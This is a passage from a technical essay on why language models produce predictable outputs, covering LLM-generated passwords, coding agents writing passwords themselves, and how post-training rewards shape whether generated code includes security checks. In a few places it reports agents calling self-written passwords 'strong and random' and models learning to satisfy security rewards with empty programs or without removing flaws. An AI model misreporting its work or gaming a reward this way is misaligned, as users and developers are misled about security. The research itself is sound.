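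These experiments used older models and ordinary language, but the counting argument also applies to programs, because any exact text of a URL fetcher is extremely improbable. The claim that models write "the most probable completion" therefore makes sense only if it refers to kinds of solutions, and "default completion" is best read the same way. Eikema and Aziz recommend a decoding rule that fits this reading. It draws many samples and returns the one most similar to the rest. If most samples of the endpoint had no address check, a rule like this would tend to return one without a check.

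Yoshida and colleagues also describe a kind of error that searching for high-probability text removes. Suppose each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. Samples will contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. But the most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is more likely at every word. In code, a low temperature should similarly reduce occasional slips, such as a typing error in a condition, but it won't add a check that most programmers leave out.

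### Fifty requests for a password

A probable password is weak because an attacker can try the most likely ones first. A secure generator draws each character from a random source that gives all characters the same chance, whereas a language model is trained to give them very different chances.

For *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 study, researchers at the security company Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The coding agent that wrote their test scripts had set the temperature to 0.7, a common value, and the researchers didn't notice at first.

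The model returned 30 distinct passwords. One, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times, three came up twice, and 26 came up once. More than half began with `G`, and all 50 contained the characters `L`, `9`, `m`, `2`, `$` and `#`. No password used the same character twice. Irregular suggests that the model avoided repeats because they look less random. A random password of 16 characters, drawn from the 70 characters that Irregular counts, has only about a 16% chance of having no repeats.

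The problem isn't visible in a single password, because the weakness lies in how the model produced it. The password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. But its strength meter examines only the one string. A login form would also accept the password, just as the unchecked endpoint passes a functional test.

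The password the model produces most often is probably not a common string in the training text, where people's real passwords are more often things like `123456`. The model seems to produce a typical example of the strong passwords that assistants supply. The setting also affects which password appears. When Irregular's researchers asked Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, for a picture of a note with a secure password stuck to a monitor, it usually wrote the passphrase from a well-known web comic about password strength. When they asked it to choose a random password and write it on a note, it usually wrote one in the style of Google's Gemini models.

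Passwords are an extreme case of the thesis, because a typical password cannot be secure, however good the training text is. For an address check, by contrast, the typical answer could be the secure one if most programmers wrote the check.

### How many guesses an attacker needs

An attacker who knows the model and the prompt would try the favourite first. In Irregular's sample, that one guess succeeds 36% of the time. Cryptographers measure this kind of weakness with min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest value:

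$$H_{\min}=-\log_2\max_x P(x)=-\log_2 0.36\approx1.5\text{ bits}.$$

A 16-character password chosen at random from 70 characters has $16\times\log_2 70\approx98$ bits. With only 50 draws, the true probability of the most common password could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, or about 2 bits to 1 bit. A limit on login attempts gives little protection anywhere in that range.

Irregular's own estimate for the same 50 passwords is 27 bits. Irregular calculated the Shannon entropy, the average of $-\log_2 P(x)$ over all possible values, for each position in the password and added the results. The first character has about 2.08 bits, compared with 6.13 for a random one.

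Adding up the entropy at each position overstates the password's total entropy, because the characters depend on one another. Suppose a generator returns one of two 16-character passwords with equal probability, and the two differ at every position. Each position then has one bit of entropy, so the sum is 16 bits, but the true total is one bit because an attacker has only two passwords to try. Claude's passwords also come in families, such as those that begin with `G7$kL9#m`, so the first few characters make the rest easier to predict.

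The two measures would differ even without this error. A generator that returned one fixed password 36% of the time and a truly random one otherwise would have a Shannon entropy of about 64 bits, but an attacker's first guess would succeed 36% of the time. Irregular converts bits into guesses (20 bits become about a million guesses), but this works only when all the passwords are equally likely. An attacker guessing Claude's passwords would break into many accounts almost at once and need far longer for others.

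Another way to calculate the Shannon entropy is to treat each complete password as one outcome, which gives about 4.0 bits for the 50 passwords. This is too low, because a sample of 50 can never give more than 5.6 bits, however many passwords the model can produce. The true entropy is probably between 4 and 27 bits, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

Irregular could read GPT-5.2's probabilities more directly, because OpenAI's interface reports them for the five most likely tokens at each step. In one 20-character password, the first character had about 2.19 bits of entropy, with a 46% chance of being `v`. Most of the others had less than one bit, and the fifteenth was a `2` with a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a random password of that length.

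This method accounts for the earlier characters, so it doesn't wrongly treat the positions as independent when adding them up. But it follows only one password, and other beginnings might leave more or less choice. Irregular also had to treat all tokens outside the top five as a single option, which lowers the estimate somewhat.

### Other models and higher temperatures

GPT-5.2 rarely repeated a whole password and Gemini 3 Flash never did, but their passwords were also far from random. Irregular ran the same prompt 50 times on each model. GPT-5.2's answers often contained several passwords, and Irregular published the first from each. Of those 50, 44 began with `v`, 20 began with `vQ7!mZ2`, and only one password appeared twice. Gemini 3 Flash produced 50 different passwords, 41 of which began with `K` or `k`. The output of the larger Gemini 3 Pro included a warning not to use the password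 because it had passed through servers, but did not mention that it was predictable.

The security company GitGuardian repeated the test with 40 models from 11 providers and 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of unique passwords, at 35%. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had between 50% and 60%, and the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. Uniqueness alone is a poor measure of strength, though. Llama 3.3 70B included the string `Gx#8dL` in 96% of its passwords, and even the models with no repeats used common patterns.

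The patterns varied between samples. In GitGuardian's sample, Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter, whereas most of Irregular's began with a capital `G`. The string `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GitGuardian's GPT-5.2 passwords and in 21 of the 50 that Irregular printed. NDTV describes another Irregular sample from Claude in which 23 of 50 passwords were unique and the most common was a different one, `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`, which appeared 10 times. An attacker would therefore need to know or guess the model version, prompt and settings, and the 36% applies to only one combination of them. But an attacker can also collect thousands of samples and try the most common passwords from every likely combination.

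Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. Claude's interface allows a maximum of 1.0, and at that setting Irregular got the favourite password twice in 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show whether its probability had fallen from 36%. At a temperature of zero, the model returned the favourite all 10 times.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so any remaining concentration must come from the model rather than the decoding. Some of it may come from post-training, which can narrow the range of a model's answers. Temperatures above 1 would not help much at the most predictable positions. For example, the `2` has a probability of 99.7%. If the other 69 characters share the remaining 0.3% equally, the `2` would still have a probability of about 69% at a temperature of 2. A temperature high enough to make all the characters equally likely would also flatten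 the probabilities of every other token, and the model might not return a password at all.

The same concentration appears in other random choices. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, such as the sides of a coin or two interchangeable phrases. They ran each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, with reasoning turned off. On English text questions, the most frequent option exceeded its fair share by an average of 23 percentage points for Grok 4 Fast and 57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other models in between. With four options, chance alone would produce a gap of about seven points. The instructions explicitly required a random choice, but the models still could not make one by writing the answer directly.

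### Coding agents with a secure generator at hand

A coding agent can generate a password by running a command such as `openssl rand`, which draws the characters from a secure random source, but Irregular found that agents often wrote the password themselves. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 typically did this, and in one case its reasoning described the task as a simple request that needed no tools. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sometimes used a secure source with GPT-5.3-Codex, but several times it wrote a password itself and described it as strong and random. In one run with the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex, the final password differed from the one in the reasoning, so the model had apparently written a second one.

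When the prompt was "Please generate a password", Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.6 usually ran `openssl rand` or something similar. When "generate" was changed to "suggest", it wrote the password directly. Google's Gemini-CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, showed the same difference. Users are unlikely to expect these two verbs to produce passwords of very different strength. One possible reason is that people "suggest" things in conversation and "generate" them with programs, so the verb changes which kind of text the model continues.

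More often, the user doesn't mention a password at all. Someone who asks for a database server needs a password for its administrator account, and doesn't say that it should be unpredictable. Irregular reports that some agents often generated a password securely when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server". When the user instead asked for a MariaDB server and then for a root user, the agent might write the password itself. In one configuration file, an agent set the database's root password to `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`. These results show that the wording of a request can matter, but not how much, because Irregular uses words such as "often" and "typically" and gives no counts.

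The agents could generate a secure password, since the same agent did so after a slightly different prompt. More capability alone would not fix this, although the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 suggests that a new version can have a better default. Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) notes that agents will also need passwords for accounts they create on their own. When Irregular had ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, register a new user on a website, the agent wrote the password itself.

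To estimate how many such passwords reach public code, GitGuardian trained simple statistical models on its 8,000 samples and used them to classify 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It labelled about 28,000, or fewer than one in a thousand, as written by a language model, and concluded that the problem was not widespread. The true number could be higher, because the classifier used strict thresholds and left out xAI's models, whose passwords often resemble weak human ones. It could also be lower, because the classifier can misclassify a person's password as a model's. The count also excludes passwords that agents set on private servers.

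## How later training strengthens or shifts the default

Much of the concentration that remains at a temperature of 1 comes from the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). When several options should have been equally likely, instruction-tuned models returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the gap between the options' logits exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Even at a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 would give odds of about 1,100 to one.

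Post-training also affects whether a model adds an address check to a URL fetcher. The direction depends on what the training rewards.

### What each kind of training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. If 20% of the example endpoints check the address, training pushes the model towards checking it 20% of the time, regardless of how often endpoints in public code do.

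Training on human preferences starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. Developers then usually fit a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that the scores predict people's choices. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

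$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a one-point lead means 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. The scores can reflect only what raters notice. A rater who tests both endpoints with a news site gets the same page from each, so the address check raises the score only if the rater reads the code and knows about SSRF.

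In training on test results, the reward is typically the share of unit tests (functional tests of a small piece of code) that the program passes. The check for internal addresses adds nothing to the reward unless one of the tests submits such an address.

### The optimum of training with a penalty

A reward is only an approximation of what developers want, and a model trained hard enough will exploit its errors. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximise

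$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a complete output. The trained model gives that output the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The first term is the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the trained model's outputs. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, multiplied by a positive number $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty.

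*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, which adds a constant $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) to the problem. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each output's probability is zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

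Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every output, $\log\pi$ equals $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that we still have to divide by the sum over all outputs. For two programs $a$ and $b$, this sum cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

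So training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on $\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) explains that the same optimum applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that fits the model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Two programs that both work

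As an invented example, suppose that half of the reference model's URL fetchers are broken, 40% work but don't check the address, and 10% work and do check it. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The table shows the optimum for this reward and for three variations.

| Reward | Broken | Works, no check | Works, with check | Odds of no check to check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
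| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 : 1 |
| Tests only | 1% | 79% | 20% | 4 : 1 |
| Tests, plus 0.2 for short or familiar code | <1% | 91% | 8% | 11 : 1 |
| Tests only, but the check fails 30% of tasks | 1% | 94% | 5% | 18 : 1 |
| Half for functional tests, half for security tests | 2% | 24% | 73% | 1 : 3 |

When the reward depends only on tests, secure and insecure working programs both earn 1, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. Both kinds double as a share of all outputs because broken programs almost disappear. A user who keeps only code that works gets the same mixture as before.

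In the third row, a bonus of 0.2 for the unchecked version multiplies its odds by $e^{0.2/0.2}\approx2.7$. The same bonus has a larger effect when the penalty is weaker. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds would be about 30 to 1.

The case in the fourth row could easily occur with a URL fetcher. Automated tests often start a small web server on the same machine and have the endpoint fetch a page from it, which the address check correctly blocks. If this happens in 30% of tasks and the model can't distinguish them in advance, the checked version's average reward is 0.7, and the odds against it grow by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.2}\approx4.5$. If the model can distinguish them, the odds against the check rise to about 600 to 1 in those tasks and stay at 4 to 1 in the others.

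The last row shows that a single security test can have an equally strong effect in the other direction. In that row, a broken program scores 0, an unchecked one scores 0.5, and a checked one scores 1.

Ideal training would reach these end points, but real runs usually stop earlier. If developers leave out the penalty, every mixture of the two working programs earns the maximum reward in the tests-only case. The objective then no longer determines the odds of each program, and chance events early in training could shift them either way.

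Whether human preferences favour short code is unclear. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared how preference models scored the two versions. The preference models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, and the version with more structure, such as a list, higher 89.5% of the time. The answers were prose, but a similar bias in code could favour a longer program that includes a security check.

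### Preference collapse

A model can almost always give an answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues imagine that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. The reward difference is then only $\log(51/49)\approx0.04$, but a model that maximises reward without a penalty will give the first answer every time.

The penalty prevents this extreme, but it also preserves some of the reference model's bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endpoint with the check, but the reference model is four times as likely to produce the one without it. With $\beta=1$, the optimal odds are the reference odds multiplied by the raters' odds, or $4\times40/60\approx2.7$ to 1 against the check. The model would then include the check only 27% of the time.

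With $\beta=0.1$, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, which makes the final odds about 14 to 1 in favour of the check. If 60% of raters preferred the unchecked version instead, the odds would be about 230 to 1 against the check. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically vanishes. They show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts.

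Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied output, chosen so that an optimally trained model would give each answer in the same proportion as raters prefer it. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Preference collapse makes the majority's choice more common, whether or not it is secure. Matching the raters would improve security only if enough of them preferred secure code.

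### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it looks familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and base it on findings in psychology that people like familiar things more and more readily believe text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

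where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The reference model's log-probability serves as the measure of how typical a text is. For two programs $a$ and $b$, substituting this reward into the formula for the odds gives

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,a)-r_{\text{true}}(x,b)}{\beta}\right),\quad\text{where }\gamma=1+\alpha/\beta.$$

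The reference probability now counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the raters' preferences. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which concentrates the output much as a low temperature does. If raters find two programs equally useful and the reference odds are 4 to 1, $\alpha=\beta$ gives $\gamma=2$ and odds of 16 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tiebreaker because it decides the outcome when the true rewards are equal.

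The test for this bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher log-probability more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from the base model of GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

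This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearer answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much a model will concentrate on probable outputs. This difference matters for code because an extra check nearly always lowers the log-probability of the whole program but may raise or lower the average per token.

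Typicality bias also acts on exact texts rather than on kinds of solutions. In the five-line example from the previous section, squaring the whole-line probabilities increased the share of address checks from 40% to 52%, because the usual check was the single most probable line. The bias would therefore favour the insecure version only if that version also had the most probable wordings.

Zhang and colleagues then asked versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, from each stage of training to continue poems, and scored diversity by how much the continuations differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. More than half of the diversity was lost before training on preferences began, so raters' typicality bias can't explain that part of the fall.

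When the researchers asked the model for five continuations with a probability for each, the diversity of its answers stayed at about 30% through the later stages of training. The finished model could still produce less typical answers, but rarely did when asked for a single answer. The researchers didn't test whether this kind of prompt works for security checks.

### When fine-tuning narrows the output and when it widens it

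Model families lose diversity at different stages of training. Skobelev and colleagues cite research in which some models lost the most during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes how researchers traced one stock pattern to its source. An open model often wrote stories with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, and its post-training data contained 3,053 such stories. A coding habit could likewise come from a few thousand example answers, even if it was rare in public code.

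Post-training can also change which answer is most probable. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared older chat models with their base versions on questions where the ideal probability of the top token averaged 23%. The base models gave their top token an average probability of 28% and the chat models 66%, but the two versions had the same top token in only 48% of cases. If post-training only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, the top token would stay the same. How common a solution is in the pretraining text therefore doesn't reliably predict what a finished assistant will write.

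According to Skobelev and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. They measure concentration by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, and divide the model's value by the target data's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target data does, and below 1 means less. In their derivation, random variation between training runs and the size of the model's average error both raise the ratio. A third term can raise or lower it, depending on whether the errors add probability to common answers or to rare ones.

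Skobelev and colleagues tested this on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, with four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Two programs are almost never identical, so they compared the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. With a divergence of 0.01, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

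More data can therefore correct concentration, but the model then only matches its examples. A model that varies its programs exactly as much as human programmers do will also leave out address checks as often as they do.

### Reinforcement learning on unit tests

Few published experiments measure code security before and after training on functional tests alone. The most direct is an ablation, a run that leaves out part of a method to see what that part does. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a reward that combines unit tests with a security detector, and they also trained the same models on the unit tests only for comparison.

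The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, the model writes programs that query a database. A program is open to SQL injection if it pastes the user's input into the database command, because an attacker can add commands of their own. The safe method is a parameterised query, which sends the input separately. The other set, SecCodePLT+, covers 17 types of weakness. The detector uses static analysis.

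Each table cell gives the figures before and after training on unit tests alone. The last column is the share of programs that passed both the tests and the detector, divided by the share that passed the tests.

| Tasks and parameters | Passes unit tests | Passes detector | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 49% → 3% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 45% → 7% |
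| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 29% → 12% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 39% → 27% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 37% → 37% |

The last row fits the tests-only case almost exactly. After training, the largest model wrote far more working programs, and the share of those working programs that were secure stayed the same. Programs that both worked and were secure rose from 11% to 29% of the total.

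On SafeSQL, the largest model wrote secure queries by default, and training on unit tests almost eliminated them. A reward that scores secure and insecure programs equally would not cause this shift at the optimum, so either something in the training favoured insecure queries or the penalty was too weak to preserve the original odds.

Secure programs can pass the tests. With the combined reward, the same model passed the unit tests on 86% of the SafeSQL tasks, compared with 87% when trained on tests alone, and the detector found no flaws. But parameterised queries may have failed more often early in training, when the model was making other mistakes, and the habit of writing insecure queries could then have spread. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from others.

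The SafeSQL result comes from 85 test problems and one type of flaw, after training on only 339 similar problems. The detector is designed to flag doubtful code, so some of the programs it rejected may be safe. The models were small and from an older generation, and large developers train on far more varied tasks. The experiment shows that rewarding a model only for passing tests can remove a secure default, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

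In another ablation, training without a security reward barely changed how often a model wrote secure code. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for secure code and others for keeping the program close to the model's original answer. The trained model wrote secure code in 54.0% of cases, compared with 48.1% when trained without the security reward and 47.6% before training. This result is also consistent with a reward that ignores security, but it is weak evidence about unit tests, because the remaining rewards gave the model little reason to change its code.

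Other recent training experiments include a security signal in every run, so they can't show the effect of functional tests alone. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares six rewards, all of which combine unit tests with some measure of security. When that measure was a static analyser or a learned security score, a 3-billion-parameter model's training reward kept rising, but the share of its code that was both secure and working on separate tests eventually fell. A model trained with a security reward can therefore still learn to satisfy the security measure without removing the flaw.

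### Secure habits from post-training

Post-training can also make security part of the default. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, treats post-training as the stage for teaching security, because pretraining rewards models for predicting code that is full of vulnerabilities. In *Secure-Instruct* (2025), fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on secure examples raised the share of its programs that were secure from 47.6% to 69.8%.

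Yao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned their largest model on safe solutions instead of rewarding it for passing unit tests. On SecCodePLT+, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 11% to 46%, compared with 29% after training on unit tests. On SafeSQL, it rose from 59% to 73%, whereas training on unit tests had reduced it to 4%. The safe solutions taught the model both how to do the task and how to do it safely.

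Training that rewards secure code must also reward working code. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only for security learned to return empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

Wu, Du and colleagues argue that models already know how to write secure code and that a suitable reward is enough to make them do it. The formula for the optimum fits this view, because it allows a rare program to become common but keeps any program at zero probability if the reference model starts it there. In practice, a model that almost never writes an address check will almost never write one during training, so the reward has little to reinforce. Example answers can help by making the check common enough for later rewards to reinforce.

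These experiments were designed to improve security, so they show what post-training can achieve rather than its usual effect. But ordinary post-training can also teach habits that users don't ask for. Models already meet many unstated formatting requirements, which Yang and colleagues attribute to post-training. Secure code could become the default in the same way if the people who write the training examples include security checks and the tests include input an attacker might use.

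## Whether models find insecure code more probable than secure code

Post-training can hide what a model learned in pretraining, but researchers can measure a base model's probabilities directly. They give the model a vulnerable piece of code and the repaired version, then compare the probabilities it assigns to each. If insecure code is more probable, the vulnerable version should get the higher probability.

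### Vulnerable code and its patches

Melo, Reis and colleagues ran this comparison in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, using 2,516 pairs taken from public security fixes from 1999 to 2022. Each fix changed a single file, and together the fixes cover 25 types of weakness. They tested six base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters from the CodeLlama, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder and Mellum families. The models only scored the changed lines and a few lines around them, before and after each fix, and did not write any code.

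The study uses three measures. Sequence log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Perplexity adjusts for length by averaging first:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 5 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens. The third measure is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token.

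| Measure | Pairs in which it favours the patched version |
|---|---:|
| Sequence log-probability | 15–16% |
| Perplexity | 73–76% |
| Entropy | 72–76% |
| All three together | 8–9% |

Melo and colleagues' main result is that models are biased towards insecure code in about 92% of cases. They count a pair as misaligned if any one of the three measures favours the vulnerable version. This rule is so strict that a model with no preference would still be counted as misaligned on 87.5% of pairs if its three measures behaved like separate coin tosses. The opposite rule, which would count a pair as aligned if any one measure favoured the patch, would give about 86% in favour of secure code on the same data, because all three measures favoured the vulnerable version in only 13.7% of pairs.

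In about 60% of pairs, perplexity and entropy favour the patch, and only log-probability favours the vulnerable code. How to interpret the results therefore depends almost entirely on why log-probability disagrees with the other two measures.

### How large a gap length alone would produce

The patched code was longer by an average of 71 to 136 tokens, depending on how each model splits text. Each extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so length alone puts the patched code at a disadvantage.

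We can estimate this disadvantage from a fix to the Python library NumPy, for which the paper prints the full code before and after. DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version a log-probability of −300.22 and a perplexity of 4.98. The log-probability equals $-N\log\mathrm{PPL}$, so the excerpt has about $300.22/1.605\approx187$ tokens. Each token lowers the log-probability by about 1.6 on average, and at that rate 75 extra tokens would lower it by about 120.

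Melo and colleagues report the gap as a "preference loss", $\log(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the vulnerable version's log-probability minus the patched version's. The loss is almost equal to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive. When the patched version is much more probable, $g$ is negative but the loss is close to zero, so the average loss is larger than the average $g$. The table gives a simple average over the 12 most common types of weakness.

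| Model | Extra tokens in patch | Gap expected from length | Reported loss | Loss per extra token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCoder2 3B | 71 | 114 | 55 | 0.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 71 | 114 | 53 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75 | 120 | 56 | 0.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 79 | 127 | 54 | 0.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 79 | 127 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Mellum 4B | 136 | 218 | 62 | 0.5 |

The reported losses are less than half of what length alone would produce at 1.6 per token, but that rate comes from one excerpt and one model, so the third column is only a rough guide. The last column, which doesn't depend on that rate, shows a loss of 0.5 to 0.8 per extra token. This corresponds to the model typically giving each of those tokens a probability of 46% to 63%, which makes them fairly easy to predict. The extra tokens could therefore explain the gap without any preference for insecure code.

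This also explains how a patch can lower both the perplexity and the log-probability of the code. Adding 75 tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.75, to the 187-token excerpt lowers the total log-probability from −300 to −356, so the exact text becomes far less probable. But the average negative log-probability per token falls from 1.6 to 1.36, which reduces the perplexity from 5.0 to 3.9.

Perplexity is also biased by length, but it favours longer excerpts. The first tokens of an excerpt are hard to predict because the model has seen little context, and they count for less in the average when the excerpt is longer. Added lines also tend to reuse names that have already appeared, which makes them easier to predict. The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence that models favour secure code.

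This finding agrees with older research on the "naturalness" of software, meaning how predictable code is to a statistical model. Melo and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hindle and colleagues, which showed that source code is highly regular, and a 2016 study by Ray and colleagues, in which buggy code was typically less natural than the corrected version. But while a bug is often an unusual line, a missing check leaves no line for a model to rate as improbable. Nothing in the four-line URL fetcher should have a low probability.

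The NumPy fix is unusual because it adds almost nothing. It moves an existing size check above the code that the check should protect, and both versions have about 187 tokens. The vulnerable version still had a log-probability 4.9 higher, which makes it about 135 times as probable, and length can't explain that difference. Comparing only pairs of equal length would show whether this result is part of a pattern.

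### The length control and greedy decoding

Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result. For each pair, they compared the number of extra tokens with whether the model favoured the patch. For CodeLlama 7B the correlation was −0.078, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and its effect was not significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.595).

This control tests whether much longer patches lose to the vulnerable code more often than slightly longer ones do. But a patch that adds 20 tokens will usually lose already, so one that adds 3,000 can't lose much more often. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 160 patches are 10 tokens shorter than the vulnerable code and all win, 820 are 20 tokens longer and all lose, and 20 are 3,000 tokens longer and all lose. The average patch adds 75 tokens and 16% of patches win, much as in the study. Length decides every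 result in this set, yet the correlation between added length and winning is only −0.09.

The two statistics are also hard to reconcile, because a correlation of −0.078 across about 2,500 pairs would normally be significant, with p below 0.001. The paper lists the log-probability measure's sensitivity to patch length among its limitations.

A better length control would still leave a problem, because a patch is just one of many ways to write a check, while there is only one way to leave it out. Suppose a model adds a check 90% of the time, split evenly among a million wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.00009%, and the version without a check has 10%. The unchecked code is then about 111,000 times as probable as any particular patch, even though the model usually writes a check.

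Melo and colleagues defend their emphasis on log-probability by saying that a model which gives the insecure variant the higher total will generate that variant under greedy decoding. This is wrong because greedy decoding compares single tokens, not whole texts, as the five-line example in the section on sampling showed. If all million wordings begin with `if`, greedy decoding starts with `if` and then writes a check. It may also produce something that matches neither version. Melo and colleagues do acknowledge that the decoding method and the prompt affect what a model generates, and they leave the question to future work.

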